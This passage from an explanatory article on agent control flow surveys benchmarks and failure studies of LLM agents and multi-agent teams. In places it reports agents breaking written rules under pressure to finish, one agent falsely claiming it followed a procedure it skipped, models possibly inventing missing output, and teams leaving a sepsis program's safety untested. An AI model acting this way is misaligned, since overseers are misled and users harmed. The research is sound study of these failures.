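The harm from a repeated step depends on whether the step changes anything. In BizAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated an average of 16.4 database queries per run, with identical arguments and results. That wastes money, but a repeated payment would be far worse. A step taken out of order also does more harm if it changes something. *MANTRA* (2026), a set of 285 procedural tasks, includes counts of how often agents change a record too early. Of the six models tested, the one that never did this in the airline and retail tasks also performed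 best on them.

### Stopping too early

An agent that stops after page 3 has followed the beginning of an allowed path, and the path is malformed only because the agent stopped there. A check on each step as it happens would find nothing wrong, since every step was correct.

Many agents' prompts already include the obvious remedy, an instruction to keep going until the task is finished, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unfinished-Bench* that it can cause a different fault. They built 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could not complete its task without breaking a rule. For example, an agent might have to make a set of payments, one of which still lacked a required signature. The agent was supposed to do the permitted work, then stop and report back.

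Without pressure to finish, 12 open models broke rules in the company's internal documents in 32.2% of runs on average. The rate rose to 43.6% when the researchers added instructions to see the task through and sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped before finishing. About half of the runs that broke a rule only under pressure did so before the first reminder, so the opening instructions were often enough to cause a violation.

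A good specification has to include some early exits. If an agent is asked to summarize eight pages and page 5 is behind a login, the specification might allow it to stop there and ask the user for help. Simply requiring eight summaries makes that sensible response a violation and may encourage the model to invent the missing summary.

### How well agents follow written procedures

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the kind of manual that companies give employees. Each of the 65 tasks puts the agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is routine, such as handling the day's unread email according to the handbook. Every task has its own version of the rules, so a model can't rely on having seen the handbook before. Code checks the final state of the files and services against about 13 criteria per task,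 and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Over a quarter of the criteria concern things the agent must not do.

In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.9%, which had been the top score a month earlier. Newer models may well do better. Many of the failures were narrow. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per run, Opus 4.8's score rose to about 46%.

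In some of these failures, the agent clearly skipped a step. One handbook prohibited submitting a request to an insurer if the patient's lab results were more than six months old. The results in the folder were one day too old, and the date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the file. It submitted the request and reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

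Other failures did not involve missing steps. In a finance task, a manager had to approve any unresolved item above 5,000 dollars. Opus 4.8 found the approval for a 7,500-dollar item and, at the right point, looked up the person who had posted it. That person was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but the model wrongly concluded that the analyst was the finance controller and cleared the item. The pass rate does not separate such errors from malformed paths, and Panavas and colleagues describe the recurring patterns without counting them.

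BizAgentBench separates the two better. Its 50 tasks come from the workflows of a real payments company, with 789 documents, some out of date, and 601 tools. Code checks whether the agent achieved the goal, followed process rules (such as getting approval before making a transfer), and left protected records alone. The checks accept any order of steps that satisfies the rules.

| Model | Achieved the goal | Obeyed the process rules | Left protected records alone | All three |
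|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.0% |

The strongest models rarely broke a process rule. Claude Opus 5 did so in two of its 50 runs and missed the goal in 18. The table shows omissions less clearly, because a run that leaves out necessary work may count as a missed goal without breaking any process rule. Forbidden steps are a serious problem for smaller models. In 14 of its 150 runs, Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal but broke a rule on the way, and a test that checked only the goal would have passed all 14.

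### Why agents lose their place

One explanation, from Qi and colleagues, is that a model controlling a loop has to work out its place in the task from the growing transcript on every turn, because it has no variable that stores its position, as a `for` loop does.

Schabert and Peters (2026) come closest to testing this in *One Step at a Time*. They gave four open-weight models business procedures either in full in the prompt or one step at a time from a server. With the server, the model never had to find its place in the procedure, and the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76% to 95% for the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, and from 95% to 99% for the strongest, Kimi K2.5.

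This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the second form also gave the model shorter instructions, stopped it from looking ahead and added advice for individual steps. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. Their measure is also lenient. When they required every expected tool, Kimi K2.5 got worse, from 89% to 83%, although they caution that the benchmark doesn't define exactly which tools each task needs.

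In a 2025 study cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the objective or got stuck repeating themselves, even though the information they needed was still in the context.

A second explanation is that rules compete for the model's attention. Qi and colleagues describe a skill with more than twenty rules, such as rules on file names and the order of writes, and say the model has forgotten some of them by step five. They base this explanation on earlier work and don't measure the effect themselves. A direct test would add rules to the same task a few at a time and record when the model starts to break them. HANDBOOK.md doesn't isolate the number of rules in this way, because its long handbooks also differ in subject and difficulty.

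Lee and colleagues found related evidence against forgetting as a complete explanation. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules under pressure to finish, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent used any work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, according to a language model's review of the transcripts, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Without pressure to finish, the models broke a rule 32.2% of the time when it was in a document, but only 4.7% of the time when the user stated the same rule in the request. So these agents mostly put the user's goal ahead of a rule they had already read. But the scenarios force a choice between the rule and the goal, so they provide little evidence about an agent that skips page 5 when nothing prevents it from fetching that page.

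A third explanation is that the system may never record completed steps as state, such as a stored entry "page 4: done" that code can look up. The model then has to find the evidence that page 4 is done in the transcript and interpret it correctly each time.

Practitioners have similar complaints. The developer bsuh argues in *agents need control flow, not more prompts* that anyone who has to write "MANDATORY" or "DO NOT SKIP" in a prompt has reached the limits of prompting. In a discussion of the essay, a commenter called 827a described an agent that had to test an application against about 200 files of requirements. It was instructed to create a to-do item for each file. After about 30 files, it began to miss some files, test others three times, and sometimes react to an error in one file by retesting four earlier ones.

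This is one team's recollection, with no model named and no count of the errors. It suggests that a written list may not be enough if the model also has to keep it up to date. None of the studies above tested this by comparing a checklist that the model maintains with one that code maintains, with everything else the same.

### When the model writes the workflow as a program

A model that writes a program for the whole task doesn't have to work out on every turn which step it has reached, but the program must work.

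*MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 workflows taken from the public templates of n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and rebuilt as small software projects. The projects use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. In the first test, the model received a workflow's steps in random order and had to restore their sequence and connections. In the second, it had to write missing tools. In the third, it received the first half of a workflow and had to write the rest, along with a program to run the workflow, without changing the first half.

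The models were good at restoring the structure. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 88.5% overall, and even the weakest scored 79.8% for the order of steps alone. So when a model can consider all the steps at once, it can usually put them in roughly the right order. This makes it less likely that agents misorder steps simply because they don't understand the procedure.

Producing a workflow that ran was much harder. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, did so in 57 of 100 projects, and the 11 models together succeeded in 272 of 1,100 attempts. Yang and colleagues classified the 743 of 828 failures that left enough diagnostic information.

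| Type of error | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that break a tool's schema | 237 | 31.9% |
| Syntax or imports | 184 | 24.8% |
| Data types elsewhere in the program | 119 | 16.0% |
| Logic or control flow | 100 | 13.5% |
| Access to data | 32 | 4.3% |
| Other errors while running | 71 | 9.6% |

A tool's schema describes the arguments it accepts. In the eight-page task, `fetch` might return a record with the page's text, its address and a status code, while the summary tool accepts only text. Each tool works on its own, but a program that passes the whole record to the summary tool will fail.

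Control-flow faults account for only about an eighth of the classified failures, but that figure is uncertain. A script assigned the categories from error messages and exit codes, and Yang and colleagues call them coarse. A workflow also counted as successful if it ran, so a program that skipped page 5 and finished without an error might not appear among the failures.

If a model choosing steps turn by turn requests `fetch([3, 4])`, it usually gets an error message and loses one turn, whereas the same request in a program can end the whole run. But a developer can find a syntax error before the program runs, and a corrected program stays corrected. An agent that chooses its steps turn by turn may fetch all eight pages in one run and still skip one in the next.

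MCPGen gave the models one attempt, and they could not run the code and fix it. Coding agents normally do both, so they would probably succeed much more often. The models are also old for late 2026, since the newest dates from around the end of 2025.

### When an unexpected path is a better one

One could object that this treats following the expected path as good in itself. An agent that departs from it may have found a quicker route or noticed something the procedure's author missed.

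Many departures from the prescribed steps are harmless. Schabert and Peters found that Ministral 3 8B used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, but some of that variety is harmless because different cases call for different branches. In AgentLTL, all seven models scored lowest on the order of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence but got 94% of the answers right. Many of the violations appear to come from models that sent several calls at once when the procedure listed them one after another. This is a reasonable way to save time if the second call doesn't need the first one's result.

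Some tests make order itself a requirement. In *FireBench* (2026), a model playing a support agent has to ask a customer 10 to 15 questions in a fixed sequence, one per turn. Swapping two questions counts as a failure, but whether it would matter to a real business depends on what the questions are for.

A path can fairly be called malformed only where order or completeness matters, and someone has to specify where that is before the run. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an account that holds 60 dollars and must never fall below 20. An agent pays out all 60, and refunds later bring the balance back up. The final balance is acceptable, but the agent broke a rule that applied throughout the run, and no later step can undo that violation.

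Skipping steps can matter even when the answer is right. One of the domains that Schabert and Peters tested, "know your business", prescribes a series of verification tools. When the models had the whole procedure in their prompts, between 31% and 49% of their correct answers came from runs that bypassed it. Organisations require verification to catch the cases where the obvious answer is wrong, and guessing correctly once doesn't protect them in the next such case.

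The best support for the objection comes from a warehouse domain that Schabert and Peters had to exclude. Because of a bug in the barcode tool, following the procedure faithfully gave the wrong result 41% of the time. Agents with the whole procedure in their prompts scored higher because they didn't use the tools at all. Skipping the tools improved their answers but also hid the bug, which was found only through the step-by-step records of agents that had used the barcode tool.

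## When several agents share control

Unlike a single-agent loop, a system with several agents has to determine which agent acts next. Each agent has its own prompt and often its own tools and context. The system also has to start each agent, give it work and collect the result. Any of these steps can fail even when every agent does its own task well.

Some of these problems are older than language models. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that researchers on multi-agent systems had studied communication protocols and coordination overhead for decades. But developers now describe roles and protocols in ordinary language, which no compiler checks.

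### Passing control

Suppose a developer divides the eight-page task among three agents: a reader that fetches and summarises the pages, a writer that produces the report, and a checker that compares the report with the pages.

In a handoff, one agent passes work to another, often through a tool call that carries a message. After the last summary, the reader agent might call `hand_to_writer("The summaries are in the shared folder")`. In some systems the sender gets control back with the result, as with any other tool call, while in others the sender is finished and the receiver continues the run. If code triggers the handoff once eight summaries exist, it is part of a developer-defined workflow. The control flow is model-authored if the reader agent chooses when to hand over, and it can then do so after only seven summaries.

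In a group chat, the agents read and write one shared conversation, so something has to pick the next speaker. Code can go round the agents in a fixed order, or a manager, which is another model call, can choose:

```
history = task
speaker = reader
repeat:
    reply = speaker(history)
    history = history + reply
    if reply contains the closing phrase: stop
    speaker = manager(history, [reader, writer, checker])
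```

Two model outputs now affect the path on every pass. The speaker's reply can end the run for all the agents, and the manager's reply determines which agent goes next. The manager might choose the writer before the reader has finished, or keep alternating between the writer and the checker long after the report is good enough.

When agents pass control to one another, they also have to pass information, and some of it gets lost. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a supervisor agent that told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for correct ones, without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor didn't ask for more detail, and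 the agents kept failing until the whole task failed. A function with a typed argument might have rejected the email address immediately, whereas a plain English message can seem complete even when it omits a crucial fact.

### Who may end the run

A single-agent run ends when the agent stops requesting tools. When several agents share control, the job may not be done when one of them finishes its part, so the developer needs a rule for when to end the run.

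Suppose three agents each have a 5% chance of declaring the work finished too early and a 90% chance of recognising the real end. If any agent can end the run, the chance of stopping too early is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%. If all three must agree, that chance falls to $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. But the chance that all three recognise the real end is only $0.9^3$, or 73%, so more than a quarter of runs continue after they should have stopped. These figures assume that the agents err independently. Agents built on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so requiring a unanimous vote would protect less against stopping early than the calculation suggests.

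Another option is to put one agent in charge. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that sets its team's stopping condition, based on how much the agents agree or on a quality threshold.

A system can also leave no agent to decide when to end the run. In magelab, the software that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built for *Aligning AI Teams*, each agent has a queue of tasks and messages. It wakes when something arrives and goes idle when its turn ends. The run ends when every queue is empty or when it reaches a time limit, and one mode also allows a limit on rounds. Empty queues are a reasonable sign that a team has finished, but the time limit is necessary because two agents that answer every message will never empty their queues, as the nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* illustrates. Some of the published code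 that Hou and colleagues searched lets agents converse with no limit on turns.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues produced MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), the standard catalogue of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems. Six annotators with experience of agents started with about 150 traces from five frameworks. They noted what went wrong without a fixed list of categories, then grouped their notes into failure modes. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours reading them.

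Three of the annotators then tested whether the definitions were clear by labelling the same traces independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the first five traces they reached only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions, and on two fresh sets of five traces they reached 0.92 and 0.84, an average of 0.88.

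The researchers used OpenAI's o1 to annotate the remaining traces, giving it the definitions and some examples in its prompt. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77 and its accuracy was 94%. The accuracy figure is flattering because most failure modes are absent from most traces; together, the two figures imply that chance agreement would have been about 74%. In a test on the five traces from the last round, the model identified 77% of the failures that people had marked. The October 2025 version of the study covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, so nearly all of its labels come from a model that the researchers had checked on only a handful of cases.

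These systems' failure rates ranged from 41% for AG2 on olympiad mathematics to 86.7% for a team of agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across apps such as email and music. The table lists the annotators' findings, with the shares from the October version beside those from the April 2025 version, which covered about 200 traces.

| Failure mode | What happens | October 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
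| **System design** | | **44.2%** | **41.8%** |
| Disobey task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Step repetition | Agents redo a step they had completed | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Loss of conversation history | Earlier messages drop out of the context | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% | 9.8% |
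| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.3%** | **36.9%** |
| Conversation reset | The conversation starts again for no good reason | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses instead of asking | 6.8% | 11.7% |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% | 0.2% |
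| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** | **21.3%** |
| Premature termination | The run stops before the task is complete | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Incorrect verification | A check passes a result that is wrong | 9.1% | 6.7% |

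The percentages are shares of all the failures the annotators labelled, and a run can have several. If runs averaged three labels each, for example, a 15.7% share for step repetition would mean that nearly half of the runs repeated a step.

Three of the modes clearly concern control flow: step repetition, not recognising when to stop, and premature termination. They make up 34.3% of the labels in October and about the same in April, although the individual shares changed. Whether to count two other modes, conversation reset and missing verification, is partly a matter of judgement. A reset sends the run back to an earlier step, and missing verification often means that a required step never ran. Including both raises the total to 44.7%.

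Neither figure measures the share of failures caused by letting models decide what comes next, because several of the frameworks fix many of these decisions in advance. ChatDev, which simulates a software company, moves a project through phases such as design, coding and testing, and MetaGPT works like an assembly line. Cemri and colleagues attribute step repetition partly to "rigid turn configurations", which is a fault in the developer's design. For instance, if the code gives the writer and checker five turns each, they will keep revising a report that was finished after two. MAST records that the agents repeated a step, but not whether the model or the developer made the control decision that caused it.

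### Giving one agent the final say

The catalogue led to a small experiment on which agent can end a conversation. In ChatDev, agents of different ranks discuss each phase in pairs, and either agent could originally end the discussion. Cemri and colleagues changed the prompts so that the senior agent had the final say. On 32 programming tasks, such as writing a chess or Sudoku program, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the same model, GPT-4o.

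The gain was 9.4 percentage points, or three more tasks out of 32, though it is often quoted as 9.4%. A difference that small could easily be due to luck. The new prompts also changed other instructions, so even a real gain might not have come from the rule about who could end the conversation.

In a separate change, they added a check that the program met the aims of the task, on top of ChatDev's existing code checks. That raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points, or five tasks. The existing reviewers had mostly looked for superficial problems, such as missing comments or code that did not compile. In one case, the review that the developers had built in took place but did not test whether a chess program followed the rules of chess, and the reviewers approved the program even though it accepted illegal moves.

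### How far the labels go

The models in the MAST study date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable, so the mix of failures has probably changed. The frameworks also ran on different benchmarks, so the data don't show whether team structure or the type of task caused AppWorld's agents to often stop too early and OpenManus to often repeat steps.

The labels also describe what happened without proving that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three somewhat newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification separated the two groups best. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, but with GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

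Even choosing the right label for a failure can be hard. In the login example, one could blame the phone agent for withholding information or the supervisor for not asking for it. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, several models judged the same final answers against the same correct answers and disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred. Many failed runs finish without an error message, which leaves a judge with little firm evidence.

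MAST may also fit some newer systems badly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that have private information and separate contexts, whereas the MAST systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It finds that three MAST modes, including step repetition, have no counterpart in such teams because they presuppose a shared process. It also lists failures specific to these teams, such as one agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

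The study has no single-agent baseline, which is its biggest gap for the present question. If a team fails two tasks in three, a single agent might have failed them too.

### Agreeing too soon

Comparing successful and failed runs on a larger scale is another way to find out which failures matter. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this for debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, they analysed 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer.

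Their headline figure is that 94.9% of these debates included a failure to recover from an error. That is close to true by definition, since a group that ends up wrong has failed to correct something. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
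| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, but premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in the failed ones. Premature consensus is a group's version of stopping too early, even if the debate continues. Agents that agreed too soon were 2.8 times as likely to later ignore a tool's result as agents at a comparable point in other debates.

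The model that labelled the successful debates did not know how they had ended, while the labels for the failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong. An annotator looking for the cause of a failure will tend to find one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, which suggests that this bias did not inflate every category. It could still have inflated categories that depend on hindsight, such as premature consensus, since a consensus looks more premature to an annotator who knows it was wrong.

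Pitre and colleagues also varied one feature of the debates at a time, using the same questions. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and groups of seven were more likely to suppress a correct minority answer. Adding a hierarchy made groups switch back and forth between answers less often, but they were wrong about as often. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting them look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The agents ran on open-weight models, some as small as three billion parameters, so a stronger model might make better use of a hierarchy.

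### A step that belongs to nobody

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a team of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In one experiment, the task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

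Nobody could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, and treatment cost 4,000 dollars against 500 for a discharge. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, so the lowest possible average is

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445 \text{ dollars.}$$

The agents had to choose between missing patients and spending too much. Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, which each received one module and could not talk to one another. On average, programs built by teams caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by one agent. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

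Judging from the transcripts, the teams often didn't run the finished program on real patient data. A single agent usually did, noticed that the program missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. In a team, the coders were responsible for their own modules, and nobody was responsible for running the whole program. When a coder did notice a problem, it was more likely to treat it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency because other people are present.

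In the eight-page task, this would be like giving each page to a different agent but assigning no agent to count the summaries. Every agent could complete its own part correctly, and the run could still skip page 5.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the explanation with a regression. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points when they controlled for whether any agent in the run tested the whole program, whether any noticed the harm, and whether any tried to fix it. These steps therefore statistically account for 84% of the gap.

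This is good evidence but not proof. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with an exact quotation. The second task was a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy. Teams again did worse, but the three steps consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. All the models came from Anthropic, and the analysis left out runs that timed out.

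The attempted remedies provide stronger evidence because they changed the arrangement directly. Requiring a reviewer's approval before a coder could finish did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager. This was true even when reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models a little. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements, and one coder became responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. This largely closed the gap on both tasks, except for Opus 4.6 on the recommender, where an 8-point gap remained.

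The reviews added steps to the path, but each reviewer still looked at one module at a time. The safety lead was responsible for checking the whole system and had the authority to act on what it found. So when agents share control, assigning one of them a step that no agent is responsible for may be more useful than adding checks to steps that already have an owner.

### Managers, debates and independent workers

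The best structure for a team depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Independent agents worked separately, and the system simply joined their outputs. Decentralised agents debated until they reached a consensus. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divided the work and collected the results over several rounds. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its members could talk to one another.

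Two of the benchmarks, one on financial research and the other on crafting items in Minecraft, gave opposite results. The error factor is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, $(1 - P_{\text{team}})/(1 - P_{\text{single}})$, where $P$ is the share of tasks that succeed. A factor below 1 means the team made fewer errors.

| Structure | Financial research: success | Error factor | Minecraft crafting: success | Error factor |
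|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 1 | 56.8% | 1 |
| Independent | about 55% | 0.69 | 17.0% | 1.92 |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 0.60 | 33.2% | 1.55 |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 0.57 | 28.2% | 1.66 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 0.61 | 34.6% | 1.51 |

In financial research, different agents could look into regulatory filings, news and company accounts at the same time, but crafting an item is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up turns that the work needed.

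The comparison is fairly strict because every structure had the same total budget of iterations, so each agent in a team had fewer. In practice, a company might pay for more. Relative to a single agent, coordination added an overhead of 58% for independent agents, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid ones.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures create, based on the tokens in the traces. They do not mean that a team fails 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible on the Minecraft benchmark. A single agent already fails 43.2% of the time there, so a team that failed every task would fail only 2.3 times as many. Measured by failed tasks, the typical factor is between 1.1 and 1.3.

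Both measures favour teams that check work before it reaches the final answer, but there are exceptions. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19% worse than a single agent, while independent agents did 2% better. Each combination covered only 20 of those tasks, so the difference may be partly noise. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that point on more kinds of task, which weakens the case for adding agents to tasks that one agent can already do.

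### Testing coordination on its own

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that developers should be able to predict what a given structure will do before building it. They propose specifying separately who sends messages to whom, who has authority over which decisions, how the system combines answers, when it stops and what it does after a failure. A developer could then change any of these while keeping the agents, their tools and their information the same.

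They tried five structures on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. This score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

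Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Two structures can therefore have the same total score even if one is overconfident and the other gives cautious forecasts that hardly distinguish between the questions.

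Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted beforehand how each structure would affect these parts, and three of their five predictions were right about the direction. But no two structures differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The idea is sensible, but 100 questions were too few to test it properly. They also open by saying that multi-agent systems fail in production between 41% and 87% of the time. Those figures are benchmark failure rates from the MAST study, which did not measure systems in production.

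The two attempts to isolate structure also limit computation differently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov let each structure use as many calls as it needed, so one that scored better might have done more work. Kim and colleagues fixed the total, so a team's messages used up turns it could have used for the task. Neither study makes both comparisons on the same tasks, which someone deciding whether to replace one agent with five would want.

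## The gap between one good run and every run

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs might fail on the same tenth of its tasks every time, or it might fail on any task one time in ten. In the first case, a company can find the failing tasks by testing and give them to a person, but in the second, the agent can pass a test on a task and still fail the next time it runs.

The reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do in one good run and what it does on every run. Model-authored control flow is one likely source of the gap, because the model makes its control decisions again on each run.

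### What to measure

Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of succeeding at a task in any one run, and the runs don't affect one another. The chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, and the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

When $p$ is 90%, at least one of eight runs almost always succeeds, since the chance that all eight fail is 1 in 100 million. But all eight succeed only 43% of the time.

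A benchmark has many tasks, and its average doesn't show how the failures are spread over them. Here are three agents with the same average:

| Chance of success on each task | Average | At least one success in eight | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | over 99.99% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

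The 58% is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2$. For a given average success rate, $\text{pass}^8$ is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. The average alone therefore doesn't determine $\text{pass}^k$, and measuring it requires running each task several times.

If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the usual estimate of $\text{pass}^k$ is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives the example of two successes and one failure, where pass@3 is 100% and $\text{pass}^3$ is 0%. The estimate of $\text{pass}^2$ is 33%, because only one of the three possible pairs contains two successes. Squaring the observed success rate of 67% would give 44%, but this method overestimates $\text{pass}^2$ on average.

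A steady overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks, so variation between runs needs its own measure. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Another 15 passed every time, and one failed every time.

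None of these measures accounts for how bad a failure is. Suppose one agent fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each failure costs 10 dollars to fix. Another fails in only ten runs, but one of them deletes customer records and costs 50,000 dollars. The agent that fails less often costs its owner about 50 times as much. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents often fail in this way, with most failures doing little harm and a few being catastrophic. The catastrophic ones are also hard to find by testing. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault even once.

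The right measure depends on what happens to a failed attempt. Pass@$k$, which measures success at least once in $k$ tries, is useful if a programmer can test each attempt and discard the failures, but nearly useless for an agent that sends refunds. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, leaves out pass@$k$ even though code is easy to retry, on the grounds that engineers care more about whether an agent works when they ask it to.

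### How errors add up over a run

Similar arithmetic applies to the steps within a run. Suppose a run has $s$ steps, each step is right with probability $a$ whatever happened before it, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance that the run succeeds is then

$$\underbrace{a \times a \times \cdots \times a}_{s \text{ times}} = a^s.$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and raising the rate per step to 99.9% raises that to 90%. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *The Six Sigma Agent* to argue that companies can't rely on better models alone. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software, but the arithmetic is sound if steps fail independently and a single failed step makes the whole run fail.

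Errors at different steps are probably not independent, so the true success rate can be higher or lower than this estimate. Suppose the model misreads the task in 1% of runs and gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other runs. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but 99% of runs succeed instead of 37%. But the error rate may rise as the context fills up, in which case a rate measured on short runs will be too low for long ones.

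The formula also assumes that nothing ever puts an error right. In practice, agents recover from some errors, such as rejected tool calls. To include recovery, let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error in a step, and add a check that catches a share $d$ of errors and allows one retry. A step now ends up wrong in two ways. The check may miss the error, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-d)$, or it may catch the error and the retry may fail too, which has probability $\varepsilon d \times \varepsilon$. Together,

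$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\,(1 - d + d\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $d$ at 90%, the error rate per step falls to 0.109%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to $(1-0.00109)^{100}$, or about 90%. A fairly good check with one retry therefore helps nearly as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

That result depends on how the check and the retry behave:

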